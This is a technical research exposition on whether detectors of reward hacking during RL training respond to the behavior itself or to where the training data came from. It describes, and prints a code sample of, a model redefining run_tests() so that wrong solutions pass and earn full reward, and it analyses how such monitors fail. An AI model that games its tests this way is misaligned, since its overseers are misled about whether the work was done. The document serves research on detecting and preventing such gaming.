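# Do Detectors of Misbehavior in Training Track the Behavior or the Source of the Data?

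## What the detectors do and how source can stand in for behavior

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a program or another model scores the answer, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, training can teach the model to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One kind of defense is a detector, which here means any rule that scores a training sample for misbehavior using the model's gradients or activations (both explained below). The rule must be fitted on examples of good and bad behavior, and the bad examples often come from a different source, such as another model, an old dataset, or a prompt that asks for cheating. The rule may then sort samples by source rather than behavior and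 still do very well in evaluations.

### A model that overwrites its own tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. A solution earns a reward of 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes every unit test. The prompt mentions in passing that a function called `run_tests()` will grade the solution. If the model's own code defines a function with that name, it replaces the original and the real tests never run.

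Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used the same hole with two other small models and printed some of the answers. One problem asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate. Abridged, the answer from Llama-3.2-3B after 100 training steps was:

```python
class Solution:
    def minSwaps(self, s):
        # -1 if the counts of 0 and 1 differ, otherwise 0
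        ...

def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed.")
```

The solution is wrong (the string 1100 needs one swap, and this code returns 0), but nothing raises an error, so the answer earns the full 3.5. Wong and colleagues count a response as reward hacking when it passes its own version of the tests and fails the real ones. They put responses that solve the problem but also overwrite the tests in a separate category. Anyone who builds a detector has to decide whether to count those as reward hacking.

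Each answer the model generates in this loop is called a rollout. Wong and colleagues draw 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts at every step. The training algorithm, GRPO, calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the mean reward for that prompt's rollouts from the rollout's own reward and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose 14 of the 16 rollouts fail honestly and get 0.5, while two overwrite the tests and get 3.5. The mean is 0.875, so the two hacks have an advantage of about 2.6 and the honest failures about −0.4. The update makes the hacks more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more of them. With no monitor in place, all ten runs on the standard problem set ended in reward hacking.

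### What a detector computes

As the model processes a text, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers get one vector h per rollout by averaging the activations over the tokens or taking the one at the last token.

A per-sample gradient is a vector too, but in the space of the model's weights. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-likelihood of the response is

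log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and its gradient with respect to the weights is the direction of change that would most quickly make this response more probable. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for reward hacking in clusters of such gradients. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so they compute it only for small added modules in five layers and then compress it with a random projection. Apart from some clipping and regularization, the reinforcement learning update is a sum of these per-sample gradients, each multiplied by its rollout's advantage. A gradient detector therefore works on nearly the same quantity that changes the model.

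Once every sample is a vector, the simplest detector is a difference of means:

d = mean(h of bad samples) − mean(h of good samples), score(h) = h · d

The score is the projection of a new sample onto the direction d, up to a constant factor. Wu and Tang built their d from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In each pair, one sentence shows an illegitimate shortcut and the other shows the job done properly. They then used d to score coding rollouts.

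A linear probe has almost the same form, score(h) = w · h + b, but an optimizer (typically logistic regression) chooses w and b so that the score predicts the labels as well as possible. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference of means estimates the direction along which activations change with a concept, provided that other factors are controlled, while a probe may use a different direction if it detects the concept more accurately. Controlling other factors matters because neither method has access to what the labels mean. Each finds a direction that separates two sets of vectors, whatever the difference between them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared several linear probes for lying and treats this as mainly a comparison of training datasets, because the probes differed more in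 their data than in their design.

### Four uses during training

A developer can do four things with the score:

- **Penalize the sample.** Wu and Tang cut the reward of rollouts that score high on their shortcut direction, before GRPO computes the advantages.
- **Drop the sample.** Wong and colleagues call this screening: a flagged rollout contributes nothing to the update.
- **Route its gradient.** Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let flagged rollouts update only a set of added neurons, which they delete after training.
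- **Trace a learned behavior back to data.** Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ranks training examples by how closely their activation differences match the difference between a model's responses before and after it picked up a harmful habit.

The flags in the routing experiments came from hand-written rules and existing labels, but a detector could supply them.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the detector is used. Dropping a good rollout wastes it. Penalizing one pushes the model away from a correct solution, and routing one puts what the model could have learned from it into neurons that will later be deleted. In tracing, a false alarm attributes misbehavior to data that didn't cause it. For at least the first three uses, the detector has to work on the batches that training produces, which are mostly or entirely the model's own writing.

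### Source, likelihood and shift

The source, or provenance, of a sample is the model, dataset, prompt or procedure that produced it. The most important distinction among sources is between on-policy text, which the model currently being trained wrote, and off-policy text, which anything else produced. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model as it currently behaves. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) separates this distinction from the one between online and offline learning, which is about whether new data keeps arriving during training or the dataset is fixed.

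The distinction between on-policy and off-policy text is not sharp. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) contrasts on-policy rollouts with those of a "stale or separate" policy, so text that the same model wrote many updates ago is, strictly, off-policy. Text written under a special prompt is also hard to classify. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the researchers asked the model they were training for a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question and kept the pairs that a judge model confirmed, which covered about 90% of the questions. They call these pairs "not strictly on-policy", because the model would not have written those answers without the extra instructions and the selection.

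A likelihood gap is a difference between two groups of samples in the probability a model assigns to their text. Small differences per token compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a typical probability of 0.8 to each token in its own solutions and 0.5 to each token in solutions from another source. A 100-token solution of its own is then about 10²⁰ times as probable as one from the other source. The size of the gap varies a good deal among off-policy sources. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and found that the copy's reasoning text was more probable under the original model than text from unrelated models.

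Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer fitted the detector on and the data it has to score. A likelihood gap, as used here, is a difference in likelihood between the bad and the good samples.

Take a single LeetCode problem and a detector that will have to score the trained model's own rollouts. The developer could collect the fitting samples in several ways:

| Bad samples written by | Good samples written by | Does source differ by label? | Likelihood gap between labels | Shift when the detector goes into use |
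|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | The trained model | Yes | Usually large | Yes, in the bad samples |
| Another model | The same other model | No | Probably small | Yes, in both |
| A fine-tuned copy | The trained model | Yes | Smaller | Some, in the bad samples |
| The trained model | The trained model | No | Possible | Little at first |

In the second row all the data is off-policy, but source cannot explain the detector's success because it is the same for both labels. Off-policy data creates this confound only when it correlates with the label. The last row is the cleanest, but it can still have a likelihood gap. Hacks are rare early in training, so the text of a hack contains some tokens to which the model gave low probability, most likely where it starts to define `run_tests`. A detector that responds to improbable text would flag some of these hacks without detecting the hacking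 itself. Shift can also occur in this row, because the model's weights keep changing and the same text then produces different activations.

### How to read the scores

The usual measure of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the probability that a random bad sample scores above a random good one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring, and it does not depend on how common bad samples are or where the developer sets the threshold.

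Acting on a score requires a threshold. Precision is then the share of flagged samples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad samples that get flagged. Precision depends heavily on how common bad samples are. Wong and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the good samples in its validation data. Suppose a detector with that false alarm rate catches 90% of the bad samples. If a quarter of the batch is bad, its precision is 0.86. If one sample in a hundred is bad, its precision falls to 0.15, and most of the samples the developer penalizes or drops are good.

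The F-score combines the two. With P for precision and R for recall, the general form is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), and β = 0.5 weights precision above recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

A detector with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with precision 0.4 and recall 0.8 scores 0.44. Favoring precision in this way suits uses where false alarms are worse than misses.

Unlike AUROC, F0.5 has no fixed value for chance. Consider a "detector" that flags every sample when a quarter of them are bad. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so

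F0.5 = 1.25 · 0.25 · 1 / (0.25 · 0.25 + 1) = 0.3125 / 1.0625 ≈ 0.29

Flagging half the samples at random does slightly worse than flagging everything, scoring about 0.28. A published F0.5 of 0.35 on such data is therefore barely better than having no detector, and 0.20 is worse than flagging everything. The score from flagging everything rises with the share of bad samples, from 0.06 when one in twenty is bad to 0.56 when half are, so an F0.5 reported without that share is nearly impossible to interpret.

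### When source and behavior coincide

Suppose every bad sample comes from one source and every good sample from another. This can easily happen by accident. A small model may take many steps to discover a hack, so an engineer might save time by adding a few ready-made hacks to each batch, alongside the model's own rollouts. If the model has not yet begun to hack, all the hacks are off-policy and everything else is on-policy.

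A toy calculation shows how misleading the score can be. Suppose each activation has two coordinates with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Bad behavior shifts the first coordinate by 1, and coming from the other source shifts the second by 5. In the fitting data the two always occur together, so the difference of means is d = (1, 5), and a logistic-regression probe would learn the same direction given enough data. A detector using this direction has an AUROC above 0.999 on fresh samples from the same two pools, but about 0.56 on the model's own good and bad rollouts, where source no longer varies. A detector using only the first coordinate would score 0.76 on the rollouts, even though it would score much lower than the first detector on samples from the original pools.

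Holding out some of the data for testing does not help, because the held-out samples have the same flaw. Exposing it would take a good sample from the bad samples' source or a bad one from the good samples' source, and the dataset has neither. Fel and colleagues built the same situation with 2,066 training images in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier can fit the labels equally well using the bird or the background. They then tested the classifier on birds shown over both backgrounds. After ordinary training, it got 51.6% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, about what guessing would give.

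If every bad sample comes from one source and every good sample from another, a high score shows only that something in the model's activations or gradients differs between the two sets. That difference could come from the misbehavior, the source, the probability the model assigns to the text, or any mixture of these, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

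## A reward-hacking detector that sorted injected samples from natural ones

In 2026 a researcher working with a single GPU ran into this problem and described it in a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of AI safety research. The researcher wanted to suppress reward hacking without labeling any rollouts, using a direction built from about 20 pairs of example solutions. Ward and colleagues, whose routing method relies on labels, cite the post as concurrent work. The method seemed to work at first, since deployed hacking fell to zero. But deployed hacking also fell to zero when the researcher replaced the direction with one built from vampires and werewolves.

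### Gradient routing and absorption

The direction served to determine which weights each rollout could change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying technique. The model processes every sample normally, but when the training algorithm works backward through the network to compute the gradient, it multiplies parts of that gradient by a mask the developer chose for the sample. A mask value of 0 blocks the update to that part of the network, and a value of 1 allows it. If the developer confines the updates from bad samples to one set of weights, deleting those weights after training should also remove what the model learned from those samples.

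No classifier finds every bad sample, so Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the treatment depend on the classifier's confidence:

- A sample that is confidently bad updates only the weights set aside for deletion.
- For a sample that is confidently good, the model trains with those weights switched off.
- Anything uncertain updates the whole network.

When uncertain samples update all the weights, the bad ones among them can train the weights that stay. Cloud and colleagues think an effect they call absorption limits this damage. Routed samples create features in the set-aside weights that are useful for other samples too. When the model processes a similar unlabeled sample, these features are already active and help predict it. This reduces the prediction error, so there is less pressure to learn the same thing in the other weights.

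They have some evidence for this. They routed the word "California" to one coordinate of a language model's activations, and the words most closely aligned with that coordinate afterward included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In a second experiment, they tried to make a model bad at stories about forests and trees. When they labeled only some of those stories, routing worked better than retraining the model without the labeled ones. Another method, which uses separate modules and sends each sample to only one of them, failed in the same conditions. Absorption predicts that failure, since the set-aside module is never used on unlabeled samples.

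To measure how much leaks through, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. They also found that unlabeled Spanish text produced relatively larger gradients in the set-aside weights than in the rest.

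Ward and colleagues did not see a strong separation of this kind in their reinforcement learning experiments, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. They suggest two other reasons why routing might work. First, a model that already earns its reward through a hack the monitor catches has less to gain from finding one the monitor misses. Second, all the weights are active during training, so a hack that the set-aside weights have already made probable produces a smaller update to all of the weights.

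If missed hacks do little harm, false alarms become the main worry, so the researcher judged directions by F0.5, which favors precision. Shilov and colleagues had already tested how routing copes with false alarms, though the researcher believed nobody had. In an appendix, they varied both error rates and compared routing with dropping the flagged data. Routing removed Spanish more thoroughly than dropping did whenever the classifier missed some of it. Over most of the range, routing also reduced English performance more, although the difference shrank as the classifier got worse. Dropping data suffers from false alarms too, so the comparison doesn't show how precise a detector of reward hacking has to be.

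### The setup and the shortcut

The researcher used the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, in which Qwen3-4B can earn full reward by defining its own `run_tests()`. Training changed only two small adapters of a type called LoRA. Such an adapter leaves a layer's weights W fixed and adds a correction to the layer's output:

output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, A compresses it to a short list of numbers, and B expands that list. One adapter was for deployment, and the other was a quarantine that the researcher would reset to its starting state before testing the model.

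To get a direction, the researcher took about 20 LeetCode problems, each with a cheating and a clean solution, ran both solutions through the model and took the difference of means. During training, a rollout's score along this direction determined whether the router sent its update to the quarantine. The pairs were reasonably well controlled, since each compared two solutions to the same problem, but the batches that the direction had to sort caused trouble.

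Hacking is slow to appear in this environment. According to *Steering RL Training*, the blog post that introduced it, the model learns the hack after roughly 80 steps, with no prompting or training aimed at it. Before training, only 0.09% of the model's answers hacked or tried to. At that rate, the original setup's 256 rollouts per step would produce about one attempt every four steps. The researcher could run only about 32 rollouts per step, or about one attempt every 35 steps. A full run took more than 40 hours.

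For the first 30 steps, the researcher added about 4 ready-made hacks from a "teacher" to each batch, alongside about 28 rollouts from the model itself. This cut the run to 5 hours. The teacher contributed only hacks and no clean solutions. Over 30 steps, that is about 120 injected hacks and 840 of the model's own rollouts, which would have contained fewer than one hack at the model's original rate. In the early batches, a router that only detected off-policy text would therefore have made almost no mistakes. The match between source and label must have weakened as the model learned to hack, but by then the quarantine adapter could already have learned the hack from correctly sorted examples.

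### Vampires against werewolves

After training, the researcher reset the quarantine adapter and tested the model on held-out problems:

| Direction used for routing | Share of answers that hack | Approximate count out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Hack minus clean | 0.000 | 0 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 | 0 |
| Random | 0.094 | 3 |
| No routing | 0.323 | 10 |

The vampire direction is a placebo, built the same way from a contrast unrelated to code. If routing suppresses hacking just as well with a placebo, its success with the real vector can't be due to what that vector represents. The researcher concluded that the injected hacks differed so much from the model's own text that any direction with some meaning to the model would separate them, and even a random one would partly separate them.

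The samples are too small to support all of that. Each evaluation used 32 prompts, so one hack changes the rate by 0.031. If each figure comes from one such evaluation, the random direction let through 3 hacks and the placebo none. If their true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about 24% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The gap between the random direction and no routing, which had 10 hacks, is borderline at about 6%. Only the gap between 10 hacks and none is clear, at less than 0.1%.

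The counts may be larger than this. No number of hacks out of 32 gives 0.323, but 31 out of 96 does, which would be consistent with an average over three evaluations. If the random direction's figure were likewise 9 out of 96, its difference from zero would be hard to attribute to chance in the sampling of answers. It would still be poor evidence about how another training run would turn out. The random direction also did not lie within the adapters' subspace, while the other two directions did. So even a reliable gap between the random direction and the placebo wouldn't show that a direction needs meaning to separate the samples.

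The zeros could also mean that the deployed adapter learned almost nothing. The untrained model hacks so rarely that it would produce no hacks on 32 prompts about 97% of the time, so a direction that sent nearly everything to the quarantine would also lead to a score of zero. The researcher's training curves are evidence against this for the hacking vector, since the model's solve rate rose slowly over 60 steps. For the placebo, there is only a hacking rate. A solve rate, or the share of rollouts sent to the quarantine, would help show whether the sorting worked or the deployed adapter simply learned little.

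Deleting an adapter can reduce hacking even if the rollouts were never sorted. As a control, Ward and colleagues trained two adapters on every rollout and then deleted one. Their model, which was trained on a different task, then hacked in about 22% of its answers, compared with most of its answers without any intervention. Deletion alone could also explain some of the drop from 0.323 to 0.094.

Even so, the placebo is strong evidence of a confound. A developer who saw only the hacking vector's result would have concluded that it detects hacking, but that conclusion doesn't hold up given the second row of the table. Source is the most likely confounder, because the shortcut made it nearly identical to the label just when the adapters were first learning the hack. But no run varied source alone. The obvious way to do that would have been to add clean solutions from the same teacher and keep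 everything else the same.

### Scoring the model's own rollouts

The researcher then did a run with no injected samples and saved the first checkpoint that produced at least one real solution and one hack. The test now directly measured how well each direction picked out hacks among held-out rollouts that the model wrote itself.

The researcher compared two sets of pairs, one written by hand and one in which the model generated both the hack and the clean solution for the same prompts. The vampire placebo served as a control. So did an "oracle", a direction fitted on the true labels of rollouts, to show what this kind of direction can do when labels are available. All four used the same recipe, a difference of means scaled by how noisy it is (a t-statistic), computed separately for each module of the network. The scores below are F0.5:

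| Where the researcher took the vectors | Placebo | Hand-written pairs | Self-generated pairs | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (activations passed between layers) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter (Ax) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output (BAx) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

No direction built without labels reached 0.5. The hand-written pairs barely beat the placebo on average (0.28 against 0.26), and with weight gradients the vampire placebo did almost twice as well as the hand-written pairs. If the hand-written direction detected hacking at all, it didn't do so reliably.

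The self-generated pairs look better, beating the placebo at all four sites by 0.07 to 0.25. One possible reason is that both halves of each pair are in the model's own style, like the rollouts the direction has to sort, although the two sets of solutions surely differed in other ways too. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researcher tried many kinds of pairs, including philosophical ones, and kept the coding pairs, which performed best.

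Whether 0.45 is a good score depends on the share of hacks among the rollouts, which the table doesn't give. Flagging every rollout would score 0.45 if 40% of them were hacks, and 0.20 if 17% were. Hacks were probably much rarer than 40% around the first hacking checkpoint. If so, the best self-generated direction carried some information, but far too little for a router that depends on precision.

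The oracle, a direction fitted on correctly labeled rollouts from the same model, reached only 0.69 at its best site. It should have done well if the source of the data had been the only problem. So part of the failure is that a direction of this kind detects hacking only weakly here, whatever data the developer fits it on.

The oracle is not a true upper limit, though, because inside the adapter and at its output it scored lower than the self-generated pairs, which used no rollout labels. There may have been too few labeled rollouts, or scaled differences of means may work poorly at those sites. A probe trained to predict the labels might score above 0.69.

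The difference between the two experiments may not come entirely from the source of the data, because they measured different things. The first counted hacks after a full training run with routing, and the second scored directions on saved rollouts. If absorption works, routing with a mediocre classifier that misses some hacks might still produce a fairly clean model. The researcher could have linked the two experiments by calculating F0.5 for the same directions on the batches with injected hacks. High scores for both the hacking vector and the placebo would have shown the confound directly.

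### Starting the adapters in opposite directions

Since the directions were poor classifiers, the researcher tried training without a router. If absorption means that hacks are learned wherever learning them is easiest, then choosing starting weights that make them easier to learn in the quarantine adapter might be enough. To do this, the researcher modified CorDA, an existing method for choosing an adapter's starting weights from the model's activations on the task. The two adapters started with opposite signs of the hack-minus-clean direction, and both trained for 30 steps on all the samples, which came only from the model's own rollouts.

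With both adapters active, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Resetting the quarantine adapter cut the rate by 63%, to 0.195, and the resulting model solved 17% of the problems. The researcher called this a partial success and noted that methods with labeled rollouts suppress hacking almost completely.

The most informative comparison is with a control that reversed the signs, so that the quarantine adapter started out pointing toward clean solutions. If the starting direction determines which adapter learns the hack, the deployed adapter should have learned it, and resetting the quarantine adapter should have left most of the hacking in place. But the deployed model hacked at a rate of only 0.22 and solved 15% of the problems. The researcher saw some effect of the sign in these figures, but the difference between 0.195 and 0.22 is less than one answer in 32, and the difference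 in problems solved is about as small.

Unless the reversed model hacked at a rate much lower than 0.529 before the reset, most of the reduction probably came from discarding half of what the model had learned, regardless of which direction that half started in. Ward and colleagues' control with two adapters and no routing suggests the same. A placebo with two adapters started along opposite ends of the vampire direction would have been useful here too.

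## Why gradients and activations carry the source of a sample

A vampire direction was able to replace a hacking direction with the injected hacks, so the two groups of samples must be far apart for reasons other than hacking. Simple algebra shows how much of that distance ends up in a fitted direction and, for gradients, what the distance consists of.

### The mixing formula

Give each sample two yes-or-no properties. Let b be 1 if the behavior is bad and 0 if it is good, and let s be 1 if the sample is off-policy and 0 if it is on-policy. Now assume that each property shifts the sample's vector h by a fixed amount, whatever the other property is:

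h = μ + b·β + s·σ + noise

Here μ is the average vector of a good on-policy sample, β is the behavior shift and σ is the source shift. The noise averages to zero within each of the four combinations. The bad samples then have the mean μ + β + σ·P(off-policy | bad), and the good ones have the mean μ + σ·P(off-policy | good). Subtracting gives the direction that a difference of means finds:

d = β + σ · [P(off-policy | bad) − P(off-policy | good)]

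The bracket is the imbalance in off-policy share between the two pools, which the developer determines by choosing the data. If every bad sample is off-policy and every good one is on-policy, the bracket equals 1 and the direction includes the whole source shift. If both pools have the same share of off-policy text, it equals 0, however large that share is.

Small imbalances can still do damage when the source shift is large. In the earlier toy example, β was (1, 0) and σ was (0, 5). The detector's performance on the model's own rollouts then depends on the imbalance as follows:

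| Imbalance | Direction | AUROC on the model's own rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | (1, 2.5) | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | (1, 1) | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.74 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

An imbalance of 0.2 could mean that 60% of the bad samples and 40% of the good ones are off-policy. At that imbalance, source already has as much weight in the direction as behavior, though most people would probably call the dataset well mixed.

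The assumption most likely to fail is that the shifts simply add. A hack in another model's code may look different from a hack in the trained model's code, for instance because one model overwrites the tests with a single print statement and the other writes something that resembles a real test suite. Adding an interaction term b·s·γ to the model of h changes the direction to

d = β + σ · [P(off-policy | bad) − P(off-policy | good)] + γ · P(off-policy | bad)

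Equal shares of off-policy text in the good and bad samples still remove σ, but they leave some of γ. If the developer takes all the samples, good and bad, from another model, the direction is β + γ, the behavior shift in that model's writing. A detector that uses this direction has no source confound, but it may still work poorly on the trained model's rollouts, where the shift is β.

### Gradients of text the model did not write

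The formula applies to activations and gradients alike, but for gradients there is more to say about σ. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives a response y to some prompt. Over the model's own samples, the log-likelihood gradient averages to zero:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log p = ∇p / p, and the last uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists the result among the basic properties of the score function, as statisticians call this gradient. Following one sample's gradient makes that sample more probable and others less probable, and these changes cancel over everything the model might write.

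They do not cancel for text from another distribution q:

Σ q(y) ∇log p(y) = −∇ Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] = −∇KL(q‖p)

KL(q‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the model, measures how much worse the model predicts q's text than q itself does, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The step is valid because q does not depend on the model's weights. The average gradient of injected text is therefore the direction that most quickly teaches the model to imitate that text. Fine-tuning on the same samples would start by moving the weights in this direction.

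Now contrast injected hacks with all of the model's own samples. The second group contributes zero, so the whole direction is −∇KL(q‖p), which covers every way in which the injected text differs from the model's. Hacking is one of them. Since every injected sample is a hack, p(y) equals P(hack) · p(y | hack) for each of them, and the direction splits exactly in two:

mean gradient of injected hacks = ∇log P(hack) − ∇KL(q ‖ p(· | hack))

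The first term, the behavior, is the direction that raises the model's own rate of hacking. It equals the mean gradient over hacks that the model writes itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for correct answers. The second term, the source, compares the injected hacks with the hacks the model would have written, so it includes the teacher's variable names, comments, spacing and the version of the hack it uses most often.

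The divergence splits the same way, which allows a rough comparison. At Qwen3-4B's initial hacking rate of 0.09%, −ln P(hack) is about 7 nats (units of natural-log probability). In the earlier illustration, the tokens of a 100-token solution had a typical probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, a difference of 47 nats. If the other source predicts its own text about as well as the model predicts its own, KL(q‖p) is about 47 nats, of which hacking accounts for 7 and everything else for 40. These figures show how much there is to learn from injected hacks besides hacking, though they aren't shares of the gradient, because its length isn't proportional to the divergence.

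If all the samples are on-policy, the source term disappears. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) writes the gradient of any outcome's probability as that probability times the mean gradient of the samples with that outcome. Hacks and non-hacks together average to zero, so the difference between their means works out to

∇log [P(hack) / (1 − P(hack))]

This is the gradient of the log-odds of hacking, which is what a detector's designer wants. But it is an average over infinitely many samples. Early in training the developer would have only a few hacks, and their average also reflects whatever else those hacks have in common.

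The cancellation is fairly easy to break by accident. Some code divides each sample's gradient by its number of tokens n. The average over the model's own samples is then ∇E[1/n] instead of zero, so even the "neutral" group has an average gradient that points toward shorter answers. Reusing rollouts from an earlier version of the model also breaks the cancellation, though only slightly at first. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) studies a method that trains a model on answers collected once, before training. It proves that the error in the method's gradient is at most a constant times the square root of another divergence, between the current model and the version that wrote the answers. The error is zero at the start and can grow as the model changes. A recent checkpoint should therefore be a much safer source of samples than an unrelated model.

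### Advantages and importance weights

Weighting each gradient by the rollout's advantage, as the reinforcement learning update does, might seem to bring the behavior back into focus, because advantages depend on reward and not on style. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derived the update for one prompt from comparisons between pairs of responses. With rewards r and gradients g, it is proportional to

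Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ), summed over all pairs i, j

In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, two hacks earned 3.5 and 14 honest failures earned 0.5. If an engineer had injected both hacks, source and behavior would coincide in every pair that affects the update. Of the group's 120 pairs, 92 have equal rewards and contribute nothing, and the other 28 each compare an injected hack with one of the model's own honest failures. The model therefore learns the teacher's style along with the hack, and a detector fitted on these weighted gradients has the same problem. The problem shrinks when the model's own rollouts differ in reward, because those pairs compare text from a single source.

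Importance weights are a more serious remedy. They multiply each off-policy sample by p(y)/q(y), which makes samples from q stand in for samples from the model. Applied to the injected hacks, and provided that the teacher could have produced any hack the model could, the weighted average is

Σ q(y) · [p(y) / q(y)] · ∇log p(y) = ∇P(hack)

with the sum running over hacks. The source term is gone, and what remains is the behavior direction, scaled by the model's rate of hacking.

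However, the weight for a whole response is a product of one ratio per token. For the 100-token solutions above, a typical weight would be around 10⁻²⁰, and the average would depend on the rare sample with a weight many orders of magnitude larger. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that the variance of such weights typically grows exponentially with length, and consider the approach impractical for language models. Training code usually applies a separate ratio to each token and clips extreme values, which Yao and colleagues describe as a biased approximation. The correction also requires the teacher's probabilities. If the code instead records the current model's probabilities for the injected text, as though the model had written it, every ratio starts at 1 and doesn't correct for the text's real source.

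### Surprising tokens dominate the gradient

Most of the source shift in gradient space comes from tokens that the model found improbable. Before choosing a token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the logits is

(1 for the token in the text, 0 for every other token) − (the predicted probabilities)

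Consider a model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two tokens in its vocabulary. If the text contains the first token, the gradient is (1, 0) − (0.9, 0.1) = (0.1, −0.1), which has length 0.14. If the text contains the second, more surprising token, the gradient is (−0.9, 0.9), which has length 1.27, so it is nine times as long and points in the opposite direction.

When the model writes the text, it draws the second token only 10% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.9 · (0.1, −0.1) + 0.1 · (−0.9, 0.9) = (0, 0), as the zero-mean identity requires. The second token's rarity offsets its larger gradient. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the same offset as a reason why reinforcement learning is slow to reinforce good answers that the model rarely gives. Injected text has no such offset. If another source writes the second token 90% of the time, the average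 gradient is (−0.8, 0.8), with length 1.13.

The pattern also holds for real vocabularies, which have many thousands of tokens. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and updated it on only some of the tokens. Updating on only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the model in nearly the same way as the full update. It also moved the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than updating on those tokens alone did.

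According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the dominance of improbable tokens in the update reverses when the algorithm makes many updates on the same rollouts, because clipping then discards many of those tokens. A detector that uses plain log-likelihood gradients has no clipping, so the improbable tokens keep their weight.

Scaling every sample's gradient to length 1 prevents a surprising sample from outweighing an ordinary one, but it doesn't change the relative contributions of the tokens within a sample, because it multiplies all their gradients by the same number. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this scaling when comparing gradients to select training data, because response length and success rate would otherwise distort the comparison.

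Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose gradients have the two lengths above and point in unrelated directions, so that their squared lengths add up. In a hack the model wrote itself, the five tokens that begin the redefinition of `run_tests` have probability 0.1 and the other 95 have probability 0.9. The five hack tokens then account for 81% of the squared length. A teacher's hack has the same five tokens plus 15 style tokens that are equally improbable, but only because the teacher writes differently. The hack tokens then account for 24% of the squared length and the style tokens for 71%. Scaling the gradient doesn't change these shares. Averaging over many injected samples cancels the quirks of individual solutions, but not the habits that the teacher repeats in all of them.

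### What activations contain about where a text came from

Activations have no zero-mean identity, so we can't derive what their source shift contains and need experiments to find out. Experiments suggest that it includes at least style and surprise. It may also include some representation of whether the model wrote the text.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had several models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They then gave the models these summaries and the BBC's own, averaged the activations at one layer and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. For comparison, they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. The AUROCs were:

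| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |

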